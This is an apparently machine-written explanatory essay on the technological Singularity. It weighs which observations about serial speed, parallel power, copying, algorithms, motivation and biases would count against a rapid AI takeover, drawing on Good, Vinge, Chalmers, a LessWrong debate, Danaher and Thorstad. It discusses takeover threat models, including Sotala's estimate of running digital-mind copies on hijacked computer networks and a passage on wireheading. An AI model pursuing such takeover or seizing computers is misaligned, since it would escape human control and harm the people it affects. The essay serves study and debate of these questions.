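# What evidence would count against a Singularity: serial speed, parallel power, algorithms and communication

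## What is meant by a Singularity, and which versions can evidence bear on?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machine minds far surpass human ones and change becomes drastic. According to the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983. An essay Vinge published in 1993 brought it into wider use. People who expect a Singularity disagree about what would cause it, when it would happen, and whether it would take decades or hours. Others doubt that it will happen. In 2011, users of the internet forum LessWrong listed trends that might count against it, and economists and AI researchers have proposed their own tests. Whether a trend counts against the Singularity depends first on which version a person has in mind.

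### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Most versions of the Singularity rest on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the phrase now means a feedback process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems at a rising pace. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

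The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this estimate, though much depends on it. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the year 2000. The missed date counts against his sense of timing, but much less against his argument, which doesn't include a date.

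Chalmers restated the argument as a chain of premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. The first premise is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

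The last step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, each machine could design a better one and there might still be no explosion. Suppose every machine is 10% more capable than its designer. Capability then grows explosively, reaching 1.1ⁿ times its starting level after *n* generations and passing 100 times that level at the 49th. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 1.21, so even after many generations the machines are only about a fifth more capable than at the start.

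Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles built into the process itself, though he doubted that they would stop it. He pointed out that small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. This is an analogy and gives no rate of return on added ability. There is also no agreed scale on which one mind is 10% more intelligent than another, but Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need one. It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with more of it. Programming ability is a candidate, and people can test it. But the argument must then also assume that increasing this capacity improves other important abilities, and an explosion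 in programming ability might not improve the ability to settle a war.

### Superhumanity, and soft and hard takeoff

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, considered the superhuman mind itself the essence of the event. Without it, he thought, fast technical progress would produce only a glut of riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. In Vinge (2010), the Singularity means that technology will let people create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Because of the word "every", a machine that outdid all mathematicians but not all novelists would fall short. The word "become" allows routes other than AI, such as close links between brains and computers. In 1993 Vinge said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 he kept to those dates.

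His 1993 essay also separated two ways of being superhuman. A mind like a human one that ran, say, a million times faster would have "weak superhumanity", while "strong superhumanity" would require a better mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. The distinction matters because several of the trends that people cite as evidence concern only speed. They help in estimating how much a digital mind (any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human brain) could do in a day, but are little help in judging what it could understand.

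Versions of the Singularity differ in how long the transition would last. In a talk to a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a soft takeoff might leave time to plan and to build good feeling with the new minds. A hard takeoff is also called a rapid takeover when the emphasis is on power, meaning that digital minds become dominant before people have time to respond.

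Vinge used analogies to argue for taking the hard version seriously. In a 2008 essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He pointed to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet very quickly, and to the rise of humans, who could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals. Both comparisons are weak evidence. The worm spread copies of a finished program through existing machines, which doesn't show that a better program could be invented as quickly, and the rise of humans was slow by human standards. At the slower end of the range, Chalmers let "soon after" mean "within decades" because he wanted a conclusion that was easy to defend and still interesting.

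### Four claims

A person who says that the Singularity is coming may be asserting any or all of these:

1. Superhuman machine minds are possible.
2. They will in fact come.
3. Progress will then accelerate by feedback.
4. The transition will be fast enough to be a rapid takeover.

The evidence for possibility is mostly general. Chalmers argues that the brain appears to be a physical machine, which people could in principle emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. These arguments support AI only up to human level, and the case for going beyond it is that people can usually improve their methods of building things. Opponents include the mathematician Roger Penrose, who holds that no computation can match human thought, and the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a perfect emulation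 might still lack a mind. Chalmers replies that the brain Penrose describes would still be a mechanism, whose unusual physics an artificial system might also use, and that Searle's objection does not limit what a machine can do; a machine with superhuman outputs would change the world whether or not it had a mind.

A Singularity could be possible and still not happen. Chalmers thought the likeliest reason would be disinclination or active prevention. Vinge thought in 1993 that prevention would fail, because the economic and military advantage of each advance is so compelling that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Evidence on this point comes from politics as much as from computing. Hardware could also be an obstacle. Vinge reported that a minority of researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected single neurons of being far better computers than most people believed, in which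 case the hardware of the day might have fallen short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. A shortfall of that size would delay superhuman machines, perhaps indefinitely, without making them impossible.

The claim about feedback has changed least since 1965. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, its summary of a September 2026 paper, that only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI. AI systems that could do the same work would add the equivalent of millions more, because people can run many copies side by side, and this larger workforce would help build better successors. GovAI says preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could compress years of AI progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. This is Good's argument with numbers of workers in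 place of degrees of intelligence. In a different loop, the speed explosion, digital researchers would build faster computers and then run on them. Chalmers notes that either explosion could occur without the other.

"Months or less" ranges from something close to Vinge's soft takeoff to his hard one. The phrase describes progress in AI. A rapid takeover also requires the new systems to gain power over the world outside the laboratory before anyone stops them, so someone can accept an intelligence explosion and reject the takeover.

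The later claims depend on the earlier ones, but not the reverse. If superhuman machine minds were impossible, they would never come, and no feedback or takeover by such minds could follow. Evidence against a takeover does not count against the earlier claims. Suppose engineers established that every new generation of AI needs six months of computation that no amount of extra equipment can shorten. Ten generations would take at least five years, so a transition that needed all ten could not happen in 100 hours. Yet this would give no reason to think that a machine cannot surpass a person. It would also not rule out one kind of hard takeoff, which Vinge described in 2008, where a single successful experiment is enough without later generations.

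### Computers and language models

Much of the evidence concerns computers, and it comes with a small vocabulary.

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Each instruction calls for an operation, a small step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A clock signal paces the work, and at a clock speed of 3 gigahertz it ticks three billion times a second. The number of operations per second can be higher or lower than this, because a modern processor can finish several operations in one tick and some operations need several ticks. Most processors contain several cores, each following its own stream of instructions, so a chip with sixteen cores can do sixteen jobs at once. Graphics processors, which run most AI, have thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side.

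Serial speed is the number of steps a machine can do per second when each step depends on the one before. Parallel power is how much work many processors, or many copies of a program, can do at the same time. A thousand clerks can add a thousand separate columns of figures in about the time one clerk takes to add one column. If each sum must start from the previous answer, they finish no sooner than a single clerk would.

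Good's paper already contrasted serial speed with parallel power. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which would probably be around a million times the brain's pulse rate. But he also estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, which work in parallel to a degree far beyond any computer of his time. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", though reliable components might make this unnecessary.

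Most of today's leading AI systems are built around a language model. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, typically a word or part of a word. It takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The calculation uses the model's parameters, which are stored numbers, often many billions of them.

Training sets those numbers, which start out more or less random. The model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers usually then train the model further on tasks, adjusting the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A large training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months.

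Running the model, also called inference, does not change its parameters. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and calculates again. It therefore produces a long answer largely in series, because the five-hundredth token depends on the 499 before it. But the parameters are stored as a file that can be copied, so a company that has paid for training once can run as many copies in parallel as it has processors for.

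### Why people look for evidence in advance

If the Singularity happens, it will presumably be easy to notice, but people may not be able to do much about it by then. Vinge expected the precipitating event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. In his 2005 talk on hard and soft takeoffs, he compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and suggested that rational planning for such an event might be impossible. New laws and research on controlling powerful systems both take years, so it would be too late to start either during a transition that lasts four days.

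A slower transition eases the problem without removing it. People could watch a soft takeoff as it happened, but if they disagree about whether it has begun, they will spend some of their preparation time arguing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the full paper behind GovAI's summary, applies the same worry to the present. Its writers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The paper acknowledges much uncertainty about whether an explosion will occur, and warns that the window for action may close once one begins. Its first request to policymakers is therefore for a clear view of how far the leading companies have automated their own research.

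Early evidence that feedback is weak would be just as useful, because governments could then deal with advanced AI at the ordinary pace of legislation and avoid emergency measures, which have drawbacks of their own. In 1993 Vinge, who believed in the Singularity, tried to imagine the symptoms people would see if it were not going to happen, such as hardware improvement levelling off. In his USENIX talk he advised against betting on any single projection. He preferred to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each, though he admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

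## Which observations were proposed as evidence against it?

The LessWrong list answered a sceptic's question. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who collected research on the intelligence explosion for the Singularity Institute, posted *Connecting Your Beliefs (a call for help)* on the forum. He recalled reading Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine, spending a week looking for counterarguments, and eventually leaving his job to work on the subject. The post was about how to make a new belief affect a person's other beliefs, and it used the intelligence explosion only as an example, but several readers wanted to discuss the intelligence explosion itself.

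### The exchange

A user called XiXiDu asked Muehlhauser what kind of evidence could convince him that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The other main critic was Russell Wallace, whose comments LessWrong lists under *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*. Wallace argued that people are safer when they keep far-fetched beliefs separate from practical decisions, as when a man who expects to go to heaven still takes penicillin for his pneumonia. He thought belief in the Singularity had become dangerous because some people were acting on it and no amount of evidence seemed to change their minds.

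A user called marchdown asked what evidence Wallace meant. Wallace pointed to his essay *The Curve of Capability* and asked what would count against the Singularity if present observations did not.

Someone else replied, beginning "I'm not marchdown, but", and listed eleven possible advantages of digital minds, with the evidence that would count against each. The headings match almost word for word those in Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which is the main reason for attributing the list to him. The table gives the entries, with Wallace's replies in the last column.

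| Advantage | What would count against it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power | The human brain is already close to the physical limits of computation | It is not many orders of magnitude short of them |
| Serial power | Computers can gain no more serial speed | This happened some years ago |
| Parallel power | Extra parallel power is useless to a mind that already has as much as a human | More is always useful, and people use it too |
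| Algorithms | The brain's algorithms are already perfect | Better ones are hard to find, for people and computers alike |
| New mental modules | The brain's modules suffice for every task that matters in the real world | Same as for algorithms |
| Motivation | People motivate themselves optimally or could learn to, or minds that never procrastinate would gain little | Less procrastination, but more risk of self-deception |
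| Copying | Nobody can copy minds effectively, or extra copies soon add little | Too little computing power at first, and some knowledge is specific to each job |
| Co-operation | No mind can co-operate much better than people do, or people could catch up | Computers and people will be on the same footing |
| Communication | No mind can communicate much better than people do, or people could catch up | Human communication technology has improved faster than AI |
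| Transfer of skills | No mind can teach much better than people do, or people could catch up | Same as for copying |
| Freedom from biases | Human biases are minor, no mind could escape them, or people could overcome most of them | Hard to say |

Each entry concerns a difference between digital minds and people, so a sceptic can argue either that digital minds would lack the advantage or that people could match it. Sotala said that people might improve enough to close the gap in motivation, co-operation, communication, transfer of skills and biases.

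Wallace thought a new machine should be compared with humanity together with its technology, since that combination would have built it. People also already share in the advantages of computers by running software on them, and might one day move their own minds onto computers. Good had compared his machine with a person. The choice of comparison matters for feedback because a machine that outdoes every unaided engineer may add little to a team of engineers who already have good software.

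The consultant and writer James Bach made a similar point about organisations. According to Sotala, Bach held that companies and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make them stronger without changing their nature. Sotala answered that an organisation can gain parallel power by adding people, but cannot make them think faster or give them new mental modules. It also tends to become less efficient as it grows. This answer does not refute Wallace's comparison for the first machines, whose builders would have the best software of the day.

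### Processing power

Wallace answered the entry on processing power by citing a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Wallace gave 4 × 10⁻²¹, which makes little difference). A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at the limit it could erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Wallace used a mid-range estimate of the brain's processing, 10¹⁸ operations a second on several bits each. If "several" means ten, the limit is about 700 times the brain's rate, and he expected practical needs such as error correction to use up some of that margin.

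His result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Sotala cited estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind, ranging from 10¹¹ operations a second to 10²⁵ for a detailed copy of a brain. With one of the lower estimates, 10¹⁴, and the same ten bits per operation, the gap grows from 700 to about seven million.

The criterion itself is also open to objection, because Wallace's limit applies to computation per joule and a digital mind need not run on the brain's 20 watts. A 20-megawatt computing centre draws a million times as much power as a brain. Even if brains were perfectly efficient, such a machine could do more computation in total, though it would be expensive to run.

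Sotala preferred a much higher ceiling. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform up to 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Wallace objected that such a machine would essentially be a nuclear explosion. In his paper Sotala added Lloyd's figure for a computer made of ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰, which avoids the explosion but does not show what engineers can build. Sotala and Wallace were partly answering different questions, since Lloyd's figures are physical limits and Wallace was asking how much improvement is practical.

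### The six advantages that matter for a rapid takeover

In the thread under Luke Muehlhauser's post, Sotala wrote that some of the eleven entries may be irrelevant, depending on what a person means by the Singularity. He cared most about whether minds drastically different from human ones would eventually take over, and how quickly. He thought critics could not rule out a rapid takeover without at least strong evidence against the gains from serial power, parallel power, algorithms, new mental modules, copying and transfer of skills, and he expected such evidence to be hard to find. For serial power, for example, he wanted proof of a deep physical limit and would not accept a trend. Both critics thought this demand put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

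Sotala left communication, co-operation, motivation, biases and overall processing power out of the six. Serial and parallel power, taken together, already cover overall processing power. He gave no reason for leaving out communication, but copying and transfer of skills would serve much of the same purpose, because a mind that can hand over a finished skill doesn't have to explain it. On his account, then, firm evidence that digital minds communicate no better than people would not rule out a rapid takeover.

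The requirement is demanding because a critic must refute all six entries. If the critic has an 80% chance of refuting each one, independently of the others, the chance of refuting all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In practice the entries are connected, and a single discovery might weaken several at once.

### How the list fits into Sotala's paper

In the paper, an advantage is anything that may help digital minds to gather more "optimization power" than people have. By this Sotala meant the ability to achieve goals, including through allies and resources as well as through thought. He arranged the advantages in four groups:

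- Hardware advantages are superior processing power, under which he put serial and parallel power.
- Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules and the ability to change one's own motivation.
- Co-operative advantages are copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps are the biases of human reasoning.

Sotala then reduced the matter to two questions: how fast will hardware improve, and how easily can anyone modify a digital mind? The second affects more than half the list, because he thought that parallel power, new modules, co-operation, communication, transfer of skills and freedom from bias all rely to some degree on minds that are easy to understand and change. General intelligence might have a compact theory, as gravity does, or it might be a collection of special tricks that somebody has to work out one by one.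 Evidence that it is a collection of tricks would count against three of the six advantages in his takeover test. He added that self-improvement could continue even then, by trying out many related designs, but more slowly.

Such a discovery would not rule out gains from serial speed or copying. A mind could be run on a faster machine or duplicated without anyone understanding it, but both need hardware. As an illustration, Sotala estimated how many copies of a digital mind could run on hijacked computers. He assumed that it could take over 350,000 machines, the size of the largest network of infected computers in the studies he cited. He also assumed that each machine was a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of the time, and that one mind needed 10¹³ operations a second. This gave about 12,000 copies. But the whole network would provide only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.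 If a mind needed 10¹⁸, the lowest figure he cited for a detailed copy of a brain, the network could not run even one at full speed. Wallace's reply that computing power would be too scarce at first therefore holds only on some estimates of what a mind needs.

XiXiDu doubted that anyone could test the entry on copying, since nobody had built a digital mind, and asked which neuroscientists believed that minds could be copied. The objection still has force for brains, but not for language models, which companies already copy at will. Whether the thousandth copy adds much is a separate question. Wallace cited the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who argued that some of the knowledge a job requires is specific to that job, so a copy of an expert worker would still have things to learn in a new one.

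In 2012, Sotala concluded that a hard takeoff was a real possibility but had perhaps received too much attention, because digital minds that developed over years or decades could also be dangerous. Evidence against a rapid takeover would not rule out this danger, since such minds might remain weak for a long time and then gain a sudden advantage from better hardware.

### Danaher's comments

The legal philosopher John Danaher examined the paper in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He used the term "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI would have decisive advantages over people. He wrote that Good's argument needs this thesis because a machine cannot outdo people at designing machines unless it is better at the mental work involved. The thesis is also a premise of the argument that AI with hostile goals would bring disaster, since a hostile machine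 with only human abilities would be no worse than a hostile person.

Danaher was not sure what Sotala wanted to show by comparing the computing power needed for a designed AI with that needed for a copied brain. He also noted that some of the operations involved in intelligence may not divide into parts that can run in parallel. Sotala had suggested that identical copies with no self-interest could work together without conflict, but Danaher thought that some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and that even ants do not co-operate perfectly. XiXiDu had worried in the thread that a group of minds that agreed about everything might lose the benefit of rivalry, which human science depends on as well as joint work.

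Danaher found the case for decisive advantages "reasonably powerful", but did not think it established an intelligence explosion. The advantages must also be of the right kind to sustain a feedback process, and he thought this needed more work. XiXiDu had similarly argued in 2011 that computing resources were mostly irrelevant, and that believers had to show that self-improvement could greatly speed up discovery. This leaves the list incomplete as a test of feedback, because digital minds could have all eleven advantages over people even if each improvement were harder to find than the last, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve with every generation.

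### New mental modules

A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Psychologists have proposed that people have modules for recognising faces, for language and for detecting cheats, among others. Sotala suggested that a digital mind could design new modules for tasks that evolution never prepared people for. A specialised method can do better than a general one because it exploits the regularities of its problem. Many problems in computer science have no known efficient general method but can be solved quickly in special cases.

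One of Sotala's examples came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue object as blue whether the light on it is yellow or red. A mind with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two differently written programs calculate the same series of numbers. Sotala also pointed out that a module for designing modules would have a disproportionate effect, since any improvement to it would help in designing every later module.

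Wallace gave the same answer as for algorithms, that good designs are hard for anyone to find. XiXiDu thought the brain's fixed structure might be an advantage, because a mind free to rearrange itself extensively could stop working altogether. That is a reason to expect failed attempts, but Sotala's digital mind could make changes to copies, test them at length and delete the ones that went wrong, which a person cannot do.

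Some evidence suggests that human mental modules could be improved. Another commenter under Luke Muehlhauser's post, pnrjulius, mentioned the Wason selection task, a psychological experiment with four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose wrongly. When the task is instead to catch people breaking a social rule, such as the ban on underage drinking, many more choose correctly, although the logic is the same. Wallace had mentioned the same result in a different discussion. It fits the idea that human reasoning relies on modules that work poorly outside their own domains, but it does not show how hard it would be to build better ones.

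Sotala proposed, as evidence against this entry, that existing human modules are sufficient for every mental task of any real-world relevance. No experiment could establish that, because nobody can test every task. "Sufficient" is also unclear, because programmers manage without a brain module specialised for code (a "codic cortex") but make many mistakes. Researchers could run a narrower test by adding a specialised component to an AI system and comparing it with a general system that costs the same to run. If the general systems kept performing better across many kinds of task, Sotala's entry would be much weaker.

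### Motivation

People procrastinate, get bored and burn out, but a digital mind might not. Sotala described two ways that even a copied human mind could avoid these problems, both from the researcher Carl Shulman. Somebody could save the mind while it was rested and eager, run it until it tired, then delete the tired version and restart from the saved one. Or somebody could edit out the effects of boredom and fatigue. A designed AI might lack boredom from the start.

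Wallace objected that a mind might wirehead, meaning that it alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Sotala gave the example of a copied mind that relieves its grief over dead friends by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. It may then no longer want to correct the mistake. He proposed guarding against this with mathematical proofs that a change preserves the mind's goals, or with long tests on modified copies. The objection applies to minds that edit their own motivation, so it has much less force against Shulman's first method, which restarts the mind without changing what it wants.

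XiXiDu treated human motivation as a useful feature and pointed to severe autism as a warning, without explaining the comparison.

Three findings would count against this advantage. Everyday life already rules out the first, that people motivate themselves optimally, and Danaher offered himself as a counterexample. Ordinary experiments could test the second, that some realistic technique could bring people up to that level, though a technique would have to work for most people over years. The third is that a large number of minds free from procrastination would have no major advantage. Language models allow a partial test of this, because a company can start a model on every task from the same state, much as in Shulman's first method, and researchers can measure how much work it gets done compared with people, who need rest. If tireless systems achieved little more than people did, because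 they waited for experiments or repeated their own errors, this advantage would be small.

### Biases

The last entry concerns people's systematic errors, which Sotala divided by cause. Some come from the brain's limited computing power, or from rules of thumb that no longer suit the world. For example, a person asked how much a company will grow in five years may answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Others come from treating all minds as if they were human, which could lead people to misjudge an AI. People may also hold beliefs because those beliefs win them allies. For instance, a person who sincerely expects to succeed finds it easier to recruit others. A digital mind might never have such errors, or might remove them from itself, and it might exploit them in people.

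As evidence about the first kind, he cited the finding that people who score higher on tests of general intelligence are less prone to some major biases, including overconfidence. This suggests that limited computing power causes at least part of the problem, but a correlation among people cannot show how far a machine could overcome it.

Wallace found the entry hard to judge because people struggle to see their own biases, and a bias that does harm in one situation may help in another. He also applied the point to the believers, arguing that if biases run deep, people should be especially sceptical of their beliefs about the far future, where bias has the most scope.

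A user called Giles asked how this should change the probabilities he assigned to different futures. One commenter suggested lowering the probability of whatever he thought most likely, to correct for overconfidence. Wallace recommended giving less probability to futures that resemble a story, particularly one in which superheroes fight the main danger, and more to futures that resemble the past. Another user, Nornagest, agreed in part. He said a detailed prophecy is less likely than it feels, because each added detail could be wrong, and that this is a reason to doubt a particular timetable for the Singularity. He did not think it counted against the general idea, which has few details, and he noted that attempts to debunk the idea often focus on a particular story too.

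Wallace's point is a good reason for caution about forecasts, but it has no bearing on whether digital minds would be less biased than people. Researchers can test that by putting the same questions to people and to an AI system and comparing the errors. No test could show that every possible mind must share human biases. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may also learn their errors. If successive models kept making those errors despite determined efforts to correct them, the idea that digital minds would be less biased would start to look doubtful.

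## How much could any one of these observations show?

Sotala demanded a deep physical limit, so by his standard a halt in serial speed alone would refute little, because growth might resume. Wallace thought serial speed had already stopped rising, and he agreed that nobody can prove it will never rise again. But he replied that if believers require such proof, no sequence of observations could ever count as evidence against the Singularity.

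Sotala was asking what would rule out a rapid takeover, while Wallace was asking what would count against one. A negative medical test can make an illness much less likely without ruling it out, and an end to gains in serial speed might do the same for the Singularity.

The LessWrong post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* discussed the claim that an explosion is likely within 150 years. A user called Shmi made a related complaint in the comments, that a prediction decades ahead with "no clear milestones along the way" is equivalent to a wild guess. This is a fair criticism of the claim as stated, since nothing could contradict it until the 150 years were up. Vinge's version is easier to test because it gives an outer date of 2030. Sotala's list offers something like milestones, though without dates.

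XiXiDu asked whether Sotala was treating a rapid takeover as the default, and complained that people invented conjectures and then told others to refute them.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how much an observation counts for or against a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, a ratio above 1 counts in its favour, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is irrelevant. Only a ratio of 0 disproves the hypothesis, because the observation could not occur if the hypothesis were true.

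The ratio applies to odds. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The following probabilities are invented for illustration. Suppose a plateau in serial speed has a probability of 0.8 if a rapid transition is coming and 0.9 if it is not. The ratio is about 0.89, so observing the plateau would lower the probability of a rapid transition from 50% to 47%. Now suppose a finding that extra copies of a capable AI system are almost useless has a probability of 0.05 if a rapid transition is coming and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 1/6, so this finding would lower the probability from 50% to 14%.

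On these numbers, Wallace's plateau counts only slightly against a rapid transition, because it was likely either way. But many small shifts can together count heavily, even if no single observation proves anything. About fifteen independent observations with a ratio of 0.89 would have the same effect as the single discovery about copies.

The table shows the same two questions with both possible answers, for people who start from different probabilities.

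| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed stays flat | 0.89 | 0.9% | 47% | 89% |
| Serial speed grows again | 2 | 2% | 67% | 95% |
| Extra copies are almost useless | 0.17 | 0.2% | 14% | 60% |
| Extra copies are useful | 1.36 | 1.4% | 58% | 92% |

If a plateau counts against a rapid transition, renewed growth must count for it. Suppose the probability of a plateau is 0.8 if a rapid transition is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. The probabilities of renewed growth are then 0.2 and 0.1, a ratio of 2. Someone at even odds should expect a plateau with a probability of 85%. A plateau would lower their probability of a rapid transition from 50% to 47%, while renewed growth would raise it to 67%, a larger shift because growth is less expected. The two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the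 starting point: 0.85 × 47% + 0.15 × 67% = 50%. A sceptic who cites flat clock speeds and a believer who would have welcomed faster chips must therefore each accept the opposite result as evidence against their view.

The burden of proof depends on the starting probability. Two people who agree on every ratio in the table can still end up at 0.2% and 60% if they began at 1% and 90%. Both have to defend their starting figures. XiXiDu called the intelligence explosion an extraordinary belief. Another user replied, "Extraordinary compared to what?" and argued that it was in some ways a straightforward extrapolation from what people already knew.

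XiXiDu also distrusted the numbers. He asked how anyone could say what the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* implied about the dangers of AI, and suspected that putting a probability on such evidence only moves the guesswork from the conclusion to the evidence. That is true of the figures above, but a person can vary the guesses and see whether the conclusions change. If the probability of a plateau given a rapid transition is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, someone who starts at even odds on a rapid transition ends between 44% and 50%. If the probability of useless copies given a rapid transition is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the result is 33% instead of 14%. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the discovery about copies matters more than the plateau under all of these guesses.

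### Replacements, bottlenecks and shared causes

Ruling out one advantage matters less when another can replace it. Suppose that any one of three advantages would be enough for a rapid transition, and that each has an independent 60% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is 94%. Ruling out one lowers that chance only to 84%, ruling out two lowers it to 60%, and ruling out all three lowers it to zero. Sotala's demand that critics refute six advantages makes sense under this assumption, because digital minds that could not think faster than people might still outnumber them.

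Now suppose that a rapid transition needs all three. The chance starts at 22%, and one failure reduces it to zero. The philosopher David Thorstad's view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is closer to this case. He writes that "just one bottleneck is enough to slow growth", and gives the example of an algorithm in which only nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. However fast that part becomes, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times as fast as before.

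Both pictures can be right about different inputs. A laboratory may be able to use more processors in place of faster ones, but neither will replace electricity. How strongly a plateau in one input counts as evidence therefore depends on what could substitute for that input. Thorstad's conclusion is also stronger than his example supports. He later writes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but the algorithm in his example only reaches a maximum speed, and a tenfold increase in the pace of AI research would still be drastic.

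Trends that share a cause can slow together. The essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* argues that AI progress could plateau only if several trends, each roughly constant for years, all slowed dramatically. It adds that even a 90% slowdown would leave enough growth for an intelligence explosion. Needing several slowdowns makes a plateau unlikely only if they are unlikely to happen together. Suppose there are four trends, each with a 20% chance of slowing sharply. If they are independent, the chance that all four slow is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. But they may all depend on investors continuing to pay for them. If there is a 10% chance that investors stop paying, and this would slow all four, then the chance that all four slow is at least 1 in 10.

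Sceptics can also count the same evidence more than once. Flat clock speeds, overheating chips and the rising cost of smaller transistors are partly effects of the same physical difficulties. Multiplying their likelihood ratios together, as if the three were independent, would exaggerate the case against the Singularity.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad's paper is the fullest defence of the view that believers in a Singularity bear the burden of proof. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that a long period of accelerating self-improvement would follow and leave AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

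At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most defenders of the Singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad uses world population as a warning, since it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 extended that curve to an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

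He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, by which he means that it has a low prior probability, so it needs strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do once somebody has caught the easy ones. He thinks this comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.
3. Self-improvement has many parts, and any part that resists acceleration, such as building factories, can delay the rest.
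4. Resources and physical laws set limits. For instance, the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Performance grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

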